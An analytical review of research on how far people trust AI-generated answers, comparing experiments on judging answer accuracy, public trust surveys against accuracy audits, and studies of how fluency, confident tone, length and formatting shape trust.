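In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3 answered 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to patients, and four physicians judged whether each answer was accurate. In the main experiment, 96 people each rated ten replies without knowing who had written them. The replies came from a pool of 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 doctors' answers.

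| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the reply (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

People gave the high-accuracy AI answers slightly better ratings than the low-accuracy ones, but the differences in trust (p = .16) and validity (p = .12) were not statistically significant. An experiment of this size could easily miss a small difference, so this does not show that people can't tell the answers apart at all. If the trust ratings were roughly bell-shaped, the gap of 0.20 between the averages and the spread of the ratings would give an AUC of about 0.56. The estimate for the yes-or-no validity question is 0.54. Both are a little below what Steyvers and colleagues found for default explanations.

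People's trust in an answer may depend more on who they think wrote it than on whether it is accurate. In a separate experiment, Shekar and colleagues told some people that a doctor had written the answers and others that an AI had. For the high-accuracy AI answers, the doctor label raised average trust from 4.10 to 4.55, an increase more than twice as large as the gap in trust between high- and low-accuracy answers in the main experiment. The label had no significant effect on trust in the low-accuracy answers.

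The paper's evidence does not fully support its title, partly because of how the physicians graded the answers. An answer counted as low accuracy if most of their verdicts were "maybe" or worse, and "maybe" included information that is open to debate or depends on the patient's situation. Trusting such an answer is not always a mistake. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, and suspicion of AI may have led them to rate some reasonable answers too low. When the researchers later compared AI answers with doctors' answers, physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers as less accurate, but those who did not know found no significant difference.

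In *But it sounded confident*, inaccurate medical advice from a chatbot did significantly reduce people's trust. Accuracy had a larger effect than a confident or tentative tone, and participants often recognised the bad advice. Perhaps its errors were easier for lay people to notice than those in GPT-3's answers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and asked those who had noticed a chatbot inventing facts how they could tell. More than half mentioned poor content, such as inconsistent answers. People who rely on such signs will miss errors in coherent, plausible answers. An experiment's AUC therefore depends on both how well people judge and which errors the researchers include.

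### Experiments with a reasoning model and with experts

Newer models can show their reasoning, which might help users tell correct answers from wrong ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested this with DeepSeek R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The questions came from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school and could follow the explanations, but they usually couldn't solve the problems. Each group of 25 people judged eight answers, four of which were wrong.

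| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Half the answers were wrong, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the last column can be read like an AUC. The best groups reached about 0.60, the same as people who read default explanations from much older models.

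People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more correct answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of wrong ones. They were right exactly as often as people who saw arguments for and against the answer. These results don't support the paper's description of reasoning traces as "persuasive but not informative", or its conclusion that only arguments for and against helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. The two-sided explanation did make people more cautious, which is valuable when accepting a wrong answer would have serious consequences. But with about 200 judgements in each group, even the gap between 53.8% and 60.4% could be due to chance.

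Experts did better in *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that evaluates teaching videos. They rated how much they agreed with the system's judgements, some of which were errors the researchers had planted. Their ratings separated the errors from the correct judgements with an AUC of 0.77. But when the researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as catching an error, the experts caught only 44% of the errors and rejected 10% of the correct judgements. With a higher cut-off, they could have caught more errors but rejected more correct judgements. AUC summarises this trade-off across all possible cut-offs, so it doesn't measure how many errors a person will catch in practice.

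### What happens as models become more accurate

Today's models answer far more questions correctly than GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 did, which can reduce over-trust even if users' ratings stay the same. Suppose people's average confidence in GPT-4o mini was 75%. On the selected trivia questions, where the model was right 63% of the time, they would over-trust it by 12 points. On the full sample, where it was right 85% of the time, the same average would be 10 points too low. A finding that people over-trust AI therefore no longer holds once models improve enough, unless trust has risen too.

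Matching a user's average trust to a model's accuracy can improve calibration without improving discrimination. If a model is right 95% of the time and a user rates every answer 85%, raising every rating to 95% would cut their calibration error from 0.10 to zero. Their AUC would stay at 0.5 because correct and incorrect answers would still get the same rating.

Real users can do slightly better than this. The next table shows what would happen with 2,000 answers from models of different accuracy if people accepted 75% of correct answers and 54% of wrong ones, as the participants who saw R1's full reasoning did.

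| Model accuracy | Wrong answers | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | Share of rejected answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 540 | 42% | 65% |
| 80% | 400 | 216 | 15% | 32% |
| 95% | 100 | 54 | 4% | 9% |

Users' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is the same in every row, and they miss more than half of the errors in each. As the model improves, the answers they accept become much more likely to be correct, because the model makes fewer errors. But their rejections become less useful for finding errors. About two in three rejected answers are wrong when the model is 50% accurate, but only one in eleven when it is 95% accurate.

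When a model is very accurate, people with poor judgement can do worse than people who accept every answer. Someone who accepts everything from the 95% model is right 95% of the time, while someone with the judgement in the table is right only 74% of the time, because they reject so many correct answers. It makes more sense for them to check the answers they doubt than to reject them. If checking always reveals the truth, checking the doubtful answers is worthwhile when missing an error is more than about 11 times as bad as having to do a check. Above about 27 times, checking the accepted answers is worthwhile too. Between these figures, even weak discrimination saves effort, because people can use it to decide which answers to check first.

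A company could instead have the model withhold doubtful answers, but this can also discard many correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time, with an AUC of 0.71, about average for published confidence measures. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%.

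The table assumes that people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones stays constant as models improve, but it could get worse. If developers mostly eliminate obvious mistakes, such as answers that contradict themselves, the remaining errors will be harder to spot. But better models might explain their answers more clearly or give more honest warnings. The experiments with lay users described here involved models well behind today's best, so they don't show which effect is larger.

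Users will also find it hard to learn from experience. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found out the correct answer after each question, but in everyday use people usually have to check answers themselves. Someone who checks ten answers from a model that is right 95% of the time has a 60% chance of finding no errors.

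## Public surveys of trust compared with audits of answers

Users form an overall opinion of AI assistants even if they rarely catch errors. National surveys measure this opinion, while audits check the assistants' answers. Recent surveys put trust anywhere from 6% to 53%, and recent audits put the share of faulty answers anywhere from 0% to 90%. A commentator can therefore support almost any conclusion about whether people trust AI too much or too little by choosing which survey and audit to compare.

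### What the surveys asked

Only 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, according to a survey of dozens of countries reported in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). By comparison, 37% said they trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news is 44% among people who use chatbots and 17% among those who don't. These two figures average to 20% only if users make up about 11% of the sample (0.11 × 44 + 0.89 × 17 ≈ 20), which is close to the 10% who said they get news from chatbots every week. "Users" therefore probably means people who use chatbots for news, and the 20% figure mostly reflects the opinions of people who don't.

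Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports an August 2025 survey of 5,153 US adults. Among those who had seen AI summaries in search results, 53% had at least some trust in the information, but only 6% trusted it a lot. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, cites a separate BBC survey in which just over a third of UK adults said they completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries. Differences in question wording and response options probably explain much of the gap between the two surveys.

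*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 51% of 5,119 US adults said they did not use chatbots. Of these non-users, 45% gave "I don't trust them to give accurate information" as a major reason and 30% as a minor one. Lack of interest (60%) and worries about personal information (54%) were more common major reasons, so better accuracy alone might not persuade many of them to start.

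Some surveys ask about particular brands. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that an average of 29% of people across six countries trusted ChatGPT and 18% trusted Google's Gemini.

| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, 2026 | Adults in dozens of countries | News from AI chatbots | 20% trust it |
| Pew Research Center, August 2025 | US adults who had seen AI search summaries | Information in the summaries | 53% have at least some trust, 6% a lot |
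| BBC, 2025 | UK adults | AI's ability to summarise accurately | Just over a third trust it completely |
| Reuters Institute, 2025 | People in six countries | Brands | 29% trust ChatGPT, 18% Gemini |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 2,502 US adults who don't use chatbots | Reasons for not using them | 45% give distrust of accuracy as a major reason |

None of these questions measures how often people think an assistant is right, so two people who expect the same error rate could give opposite responses.

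### What the audits counted

The EBU and the BBC carried out one of the largest audits of AI answers to news questions. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists graded 2,709 answers. Of these, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). More than half of the answers with a significant issue therefore had no significant accuracy problem.

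The wording of the questions may have contributed to the sourcing problems. Each question began with a request that few ordinary users would write, such as "Use DW sources where possible" (DW is a German broadcaster). Gemini often named the broadcaster without linking to it, and the EBU suggests that the request may have caused this. 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing issue, compared with 24% or less for the other assistants. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because they worry about losing visitors to AI assistants and want more control over how assistants use their work. This is a reason to want outside graders as well, even though the broadcasters' grades may be right.

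Other audits look mainly at sources. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, tested how eight AI search tools cite news and found errors in most of its tests. The centre's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (CJR, 2026) describes invented links, quotes attributed to the wrong source, and links to copies of articles rather than the originals. A link to a copy may deprive a publisher of a visitor but give the reader the same text, so a bad citation score doesn't necessarily mean that the answer was false.

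The same caution applies to an audit of Evrópuvefur, a government-funded Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) had Gemini models answer 287 questions twice, once using the service's archive of expert-written articles and once by searching the web. Reviewers examined 187 of the web answers and flagged at least one source in 65 of them (35%). Each answer cited about six sources, and the share of all citations flagged was lower, at about 10%. The paper calls the reviewers domain experts, but they were five social science students with a background in European affairs. A language model wrote the questions.

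The reviewers most often objected to a page because it came from a partisan outlet or was an opinion piece. An answer can cite such a page and still be true, and the reviewers judged the answer factually accurate in 81% of their evaluations of web answers. Answers with a flagged source did worse on all four criteria for fluency and topical fit. For example, 73% of them read well in Icelandic, compared with 83% of the others. None of the four differences was statistically significant, but an audit of this size could easily miss a modest one, so Einarsson and colleagues go too far in concluding that fluency and topical fit "carry no signal" about the quality of an answer's sources.

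Three audits of election answers from the first half of 2026 show how much depends on the definition of an error:

- For States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search common voting questions in January and February. They found no factual errors in 402 responses.
- Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on an audit by Forum AI of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections had at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.
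- In June, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models on questions about voting in ten US states. Of the English answers, 6% were inaccurate, another 6% were out of date and 16% left out something a voter would need.

The 0% figure from States United is less impressive than it looks because the researchers did not count omissions as errors, and ChatGPT's list of candidates for governor was incomplete in about 89% of cases. De la Fuente and colleagues would probably have classified many of these answers as incomplete. In early February, Google also began replacing its written summaries of election topics with lists of links, which make no claims that could be false. All 79 responses collected through one of the test accounts were lists of links.

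The number of claims in an answer also affects the score when auditors count answers with "at least one" error. If each claim has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, a three-claim answer has a 6% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.98³), and a 20-claim answer has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰). Two chatbots with the same accuracy per claim could therefore get very different scores because one writes longer answers.

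### Why subtracting the numbers does not work

The EBU and BBC describe public trust in AI as "misplaced confidence", citing the British survey alongside their audit. They may be right that many people trust assistants too much, but comparing the two results can't show this, because the survey gives a percentage of people and the audit a percentage of answers.

Suppose that 80% of people say they trust a chatbot and that 80% of its answers are correct. If the people who trust it believe every answer and the other 20% believe none, nobody's trust matches the chatbot's accuracy, yet subtracting one percentage from the other gives a trust gap of zero.

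The audited questions may also differ from the ones people ask. In the EBU and BBC audit, journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. Someone who asks nine questions like the first for every one like the second would expect such issues in about 13% of answers (0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 48%). With the ratio reversed, the figure is about 44%. These two people could give the same assistant very different trust ratings even if both described their experience accurately.

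Some auditors choose difficult questions on purpose. De la Fuente and colleagues picked states with recent changes to election rules, lawsuits or a history of controversy, and they warn that their results don't estimate typical performance nationwide. This is a sensible way to find errors that could make someone lose their vote, but the resulting error rate is a poor standard for judging the public's general trust.

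People also use assistants for things that no accuracy audit covers. Among the American chatbot users Gottfried and colleagues surveyed, 86% use chatbots to search for information, but only 27% get news from them. About half use them for fun, and about half use them to create or edit images or videos. When a survey asks these users whether they trust ChatGPT, they may be thinking of a birthday poem or a spreadsheet formula.

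Surveys and audits are easier to compare when they cover the same product and subject, but they can still measure different things. According to States United, a study commissioned by *The New York Times* found that Google's AI search summaries cited sources that didn't support their claims between 37% and 56% of the time, depending on the model. The study is a fairly close match for Pew's question about AI search summaries, but Pew asked about trust in the information, which can be correct even if the linked page doesn't support it.

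### Whether trust follows accuracy across systems, countries and years

Trust ratings could still be useful if they ranked systems in the right order, and the brand figures are weak evidence that they do. More people trust ChatGPT than Gemini, and ChatGPT did better in the EBU and BBC audit, where 36% of its answers had a significant issue, compared with 76% of Gemini's. In the election audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, 89% of the English answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were accurate and complete, compared with 84% of those from Gemini 3.5 Flash, but with 150 questions per model that difference could be due to chance.

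With only two systems, a measure unrelated to accuracy would rank them correctly half the time. Familiarity could also produce this order, since people who have never used a chatbot have little reason to say they trust it. 44% of Americans use ChatGPT and 24% use Gemini. Comparing trust among each chatbot's users would reduce this problem.

The audits don't agree on a ranking either. Gemini came last of four assistants in the EBU and BBC audit but second of six in the election audit, where it beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 (64%) and Grok 4.3 (66%) by a wide margin. Google had released newer models between the two audits, and the election audit did not penalise missing links. No single trust ranking could match both results, so anyone comparing trust with accuracy has to decide first which kind of accuracy to measure.

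Comparisons between countries are even harder. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across the participating broadcasters. Each group graded only about 120 answers, but chance would usually move a rate of 45% by no more than about nine points in either direction, so most of this spread must have other causes. The assistants may be worse in some languages, or some journalists may be stricter. The EBU warns against using the audit to compare countries. The Reuters Institute found that trust in chatbots for news is higher in countries where more people use them, but this does not link trust to accuracy.

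Comparing languages is a cleaner test because auditors can ask the same question in both. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 71% of answers were accurate and complete in English and 55% in Spanish, and every model did worse in Spanish. If trust followed accuracy, people who use chatbots in Spanish should trust them less than people who use them in English do. A trust survey could check this by asking people which language they use with chatbots.

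Accuracy has improved over time. In the BBC's own results from two rounds of testing, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, a drop too large to be explained by chance. The later round used the free versions of the assistants, which would normally make the results worse. Between States United's rounds in autumn 2025 and early 2026, the share of responses with factual errors fell from 6.9% to zero for Google and from 8.2% to zero for ChatGPT.

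Pew asked Americans in August 2024 and February 2026 how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Both times, 59% chose "not too much" or "none", and 8% chose one of the two most positive options. Meanwhile, the share who said they used chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, although Pew changed the wording of the chatbot question slightly. Confidence that a company is responsible differs from confidence in its chatbot's answers, so a survey that combined the two could show flat trust even while answers improved quickly.

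### Under-trust, and use without trust

People who avoid chatbots may trust them too little. In the election audit, even the weakest model gave accurate and complete English answers to 61% of questions, which were chosen partly for their difficulty. When the researchers asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims about elections, each of the six models endorsed the claim at most 4% of the time. People who assume that chatbots mostly repeat false rumours about voting are wrong about current models.

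Low trust does not always mean that people underestimate how accurate chatbots are. A voter who can find the deadline on an official website has a good reason to prefer the website to a chatbot that is right nine times out of ten. Non-users who say they don't trust chatbots to be accurate might have a realistic idea of the error rate and want a lower one.

The 27-point gap in trust between users and non-users has at least three possible explanations. Non-users may underestimate chatbots because they have little experience of them. Users may overestimate chatbots because they miss errors, as the experiments on lay judgement suggest. Or people who already trusted chatbots may have been more likely to start using them. Researchers could distinguish between these by following the same people before and after they start using chatbots, and by checking the answers they receive. The gap in a single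 survey is not evidence of over-trust or under-trust.

Many people use assistants without saying they trust them. If 44% of those who use chatbots for news trust the news they get, the other 56% distrust it or have no firm view. Pew's figures suggest the same about AI search summaries. At most 95% of Americans could have seen one by August 2025, so no more than about half of adults had at least some trust in them. Six months later, 60% of adults said they read them. Unless trust rose sharply in between, at least one adult in ten reads summaries they don't much trust.

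Convenience is one reason people use AI answers they know are imperfect. CJR describes interviews with 20 people who use AI to follow the news, all of whom preferred it to going directly to a publisher. According to Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, "They know the answers they are getting are not perfect", but they found the speed worth it for most purposes. They still turned to established news outlets for important stories. Twenty people can't represent the public, but Pew Research Center (2026) found a similar attitude in a large survey, in which people who use chatbots for health information were more likely to call it convenient than accurate. Yet in a June 2026 Pew survey, about half of these users rated the information really helpful. People can evidently find information helpful without being sure it is accurate, perhaps because it gives them questions to take to a doctor.

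Using an assistant without fully trusting it can be sensible if its errors do little harm or are easy to catch. It is riskier if people say they are sceptical but act on the answers anyway. These surveys don't distinguish between these cases, because people can read a summary without believing it. Their subsequent behaviour, such as opening a source, is better evidence of reliance.

Trust helps predict who uses chatbots for news, but not very precisely. The Reuters Institute reports that people who trust chatbots are several times more likely to use them for news. Its figures imply that about 24% of people who trust news from chatbots use them for it, compared with about 8% of everyone else. That difference would help a company forecast demand, but the company would still have to explain why about three-quarters of the people who trust news from chatbots don't use them for it.

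## How fluency, tone and length raise trust

Surveys and audits can't explain why people trust one answer more than another, so researchers show people answers that differ in style and compare the ratings. Long explanations and confident wording can make people surer of individual answers, but tone often doesn't change their trust in the system. The evidence about grammar and formatting is weaker, because the best-known experiments changed other features at the same time.

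### From easy reading to belief

Suppose someone who doesn't know where Osorno is reads that it is in Chile. The sentence is easy to take in, perhaps because the print is clear or because they have seen the claim before. This ease, which psychologists call processing fluency, makes the claim feel familiar or right. The reader then treats that feeling as evidence that the claim is true, without asking where the feeling came from.

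According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, fluency raises trust because people notice their feelings more than what caused them. A feeling of ease can be evidence of quality, since a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. But clear print produces the same feeling, whether or not the argument is coherent.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether statements seem truer when they are easier to read. They asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" were true. On a white screen, some statements appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier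 ones significantly more often. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. If the judgements were roughly bell-shaped, an easy-to-read statement would seem truer than a harder one in about 54% of random pairs, compared with 50% if colour made no difference.

Even this small effect may not be real. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online experiments in which people read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them. An unexpected switch from hard-to-read to easy-to-read text made no difference either, although some psychologists think such switches are what matters. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with earlier ones, the effect of contrast looked less robust than researchers had thought.

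The effect of repetition is much better supported. In a typical experiment, people read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. They then rate the truth of a second set, which mixes statements from the first with new ones. They tend to rate the repeated statements as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the climate experiment, repetition made sceptics' claims seem truer even to people who accept climate science.

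*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that repeated statements tend to seem truer than new ones. The estimated average effect was 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), which means the repeated statement would seem truer in about 60% of random pairs of one repeated and one new statement. The estimate is corrected for small studies with weak results, which seem to be missing from the literature. The effect varied a lot between studies. Earlier research cited in the review found it even in people who knew the relevant facts or had a financial incentive to be accurate, but not reliably for extremely implausible statements.

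Repetition may not make statements seem true only by making them easier to process. Ye and colleagues describe another theory, in which repetition strengthens the links between a statement's ideas in memory, and people judge it true because those ideas now fit together. If this is the main reason, well-written text won't necessarily have the same effect. Chatbot users also usually read an answer only once, so the 0.37 isn't an estimate of how much good prose raises trust in AI.

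People can also learn to treat fluency as a sign that a statement is false. *Reversing the Truth Effect* reports an experiment in which a learning phase changed the relationship between fluency and truth, and people then found fluent statements less believable. In a further experiment, people who had learned this from colour contrast also applied it to repeated statements. Users might likewise become suspicious of polished AI answers, but only if they found out often enough that such answers were wrong.

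### A style that outran accuracy

The best-known demonstration with AI answers is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), written when many developers were training small open models to copy ChatGPT. The researchers trained versions of Meta's LLaMA on ChatGPT answers that people had shared online. About 70 paid online workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

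Training made the imitation models' answers more like ChatGPT's but did not make the models more knowledgeable. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the larger LLaMA model's score fell from 20 to 15 after the training, while ChatGPT scored 31. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. Answer lengths also became more like ChatGPT's.

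Style probably deceived the crowdworkers to some extent, as Gudibande and colleagues conclude, but some of the praise was deserved, because the original models often failed to follow instructions and the imitations stayed on task. The experiment doesn't show how often the crowdworkers preferred a false answer to a true one, because they didn't rate the answers to the factual test. It also can't show whether they liked the tone, length or formatting, because all three changed together.

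To separate the effects of grammatical polish, tone, length and formatting on trust, researchers need versions of an answer that state the same facts but differ in only one of these features. Polish is freedom from errors and awkward phrasing, tone is how sure the answer sounds, length is word count, and formatting is the use of lists, headings and similar devices. An answer can have one without the others. For example, "Definitely Rio" sounds confident but is short and unformatted.

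### Confident tone

In another 2023 experiment, reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tried to isolate tone by giving models hidden instructions to be either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked which answers contained factual errors. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused to help.

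| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found the most errors there. But the answers did not state the same facts, and Hosking and colleagues note that the cautious ones tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Each of the researchers' percentages is also based on only about 60 answers, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that crowdworkers reported less than a third as many errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones, with no sign that the assertive answers were more accurate.

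A general impression of quality may explain part of this. Hosking and colleagues also showed crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different question. The swap made these answers irrelevant but no less true, yet crowdworkers marked them as factually wrong more often. They may have decided that an answer was bad and then assumed it contained errors, and an assertive tone could have the opposite effect.

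In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional search engine. Half of these answers were correct, and the researchers based them all on replies from Microsoft's Copilot. In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge instead of a plain "Yes" or "No". One group saw personal hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The rest of each answer was identical.

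| | No hedges | Personal hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the system's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Gave the same answer as the system | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Beliefs about the system's trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Intention to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

Personal hedges significantly changed every measure in the table except beliefs about trustworthiness. Kim and colleagues measured those beliefs with six statements about qualities such as the system's ability and integrity, and the averages for all three groups were close to 4. A researcher who used only this scale would have concluded that hedging had no effect on trust, even though personal hedges reduced people's intention to use the system by about a third of a point.

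The impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of these averages, but they did lower confidence in the answers that contained them. Among participants who saw these hedges, average confidence was 3.65 for hedged answers and 3.95 for the others. People who see both kinds of answer can compare them, which may make a hedge more noticeable.

The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge was not a sign that an answer was wrong. People in the personal-hedge group were about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%). This suggests that the hedges made them warier of the whole system, which helped because the system was wrong half the time. People who had no AI answers got 74.2% right, which was better than those who saw unhedged ones. With a system that is right 95% of the time, random hedging would probably do more harm than good.

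Newer experiments also find that tone can affect how people judge an answer without changing their trust ratings. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture of a social situation, with an AI's moral verdict and its reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers varied the tone by swapping words such as "might" and "definitely". Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

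A confident tone reduced the odds that someone would report an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone, which would lower a 50% chance of reporting one to about 38%. Trust and agreement barely changed. The estimate of 39% covers both sound and flawed explanations, and people reported errors in 15.5% of the sound ones, so the confident tone may have prevented some false reports as well as some correct ones.

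Participants in Park and colleagues' study trusted the system less when its reasoning was flawed, especially when the flaw was obvious. Average trust was 3.23 out of 7 for sound reasoning, 2.33 when the reasoning contradicted itself and 2.22 when it invented a detail. Omissions were harder to notice and reduced trust only to 2.86. People who reported an error also tended to trust the system less, so Park and colleagues overstate their results when they describe trust as "decoupled" from error detection. The study used moral verdicts about pictures, which may not be a good guide to how people judge factual answers.

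A more confident tone isn't always more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 Americans how likely claims were to be true, or how much they agreed with opinions, before and after reading an AI's response. Detailed responses with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident ones also moved people toward the AI's view, but persuaded fewer of them to switch sides. When the AI expressed low confidence, people were more likely to move away from its view, often because they had misunderstood which side it was on. An experiment that compares only hedged and confident answers would not show the stronger effect of moderate confidence.

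Stated certainty can also have small effects. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about 0.25 points more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. The correctness of the advice made a difference of about 0.14 points. Accuracy mattered more than tone in the medical experiment *But it sounded confident*, perhaps because the errors in that experiment were easier to notice.

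People may also pay less attention to tone once they have seen how a system performs. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Rechkemmer and Yin found that a system's stated confidence affected whether people believed its answers, but the accuracy people had observed more strongly affected whether they accepted them. Most of the experiments described here gave people little or no information about the system's past accuracy, so their results may overstate how much tone matters to regular users.

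### Grammar and simple language

Grammar is hard to study with ordinary AI answers because the models make so few mistakes. Hosking and colleagues checked for grammar and spelling errors in their first experiment, but only about 1% of the answers had any, too few to show an effect on quality ratings. They dropped the category from the experiment on tone. Because errors are so rare, grammar is unlikely to explain why people trust one leading assistant more than another in English. It may matter more in languages with fewer speakers, such as Icelandic, where reviewers in the audit of EU information found that many answers did not read well.

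Human evaluators sometimes accept fluent answers that are wrong. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-formed but wrong answers. They also confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. But the researchers changed both the tasks and the evaluation forms between rounds. They also did not compare each answer with a badly written version, so evaluators might have accepted the same errors in clumsy prose.

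A direct test would take one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question and add the same number of spelling and grammar mistakes to a copy of each. If people trusted both clean versions more, polish would be raising trust regardless of accuracy. If the mistakes reduced trust mainly in the incorrect answer, they might be prompting people to read more carefully.

The evidence on simple language does not fit the fluency theory well. Under that theory, people should find simple answers more believable because simple words are easier to process than technical ones. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either as if to a child or like an expert. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, which is not a significant difference. Technical language may have made the answers harder to read but also made the writer seem more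 knowledgeable, and these effects could have cancelled out. The facts differed between versions here too.

### Length and detail

Length has a clearer effect. Steyvers and colleagues varied length independently of accuracy, and their experiment is the best evidence here that extra words alone can raise confidence.

Other studies don't separate length from content. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers rated longer answers higher until the answers became repetitive. They weren't comparing long and short versions of the same answer, so the longer ones may have been more useful, just as a recipe that includes the quantities is more useful than one that leaves them out.

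Wu and colleagues' detailed responses contained more facts, statistics and named sources than the others. If true, these are reasons to believe a claim, so someone who changes their mind after reading them isn't necessarily being swayed by style. Testing the effect of length alone would require padding an answer with words that add no information. If people still trusted the padded version more, it would be fair to call that a bias.

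A preference for longer answers might have made sense when people wrote them. Someone who writes three careful paragraphs has usually spent longer on a question than someone who writes one line, so length is a rough sign of effort. It is a less useful sign when a language model writes the answer, because the model can produce either length in seconds.

### Formatting and finished-looking work

The imitation models show how quickly a model can learn to copy another's formatting, but not whether lists make people trust answers more. A list could help readers find and check a claim, or it could make guesses look organised. Longer answers also tend to have more formatting, so some public chatbot rankings adjust for both.

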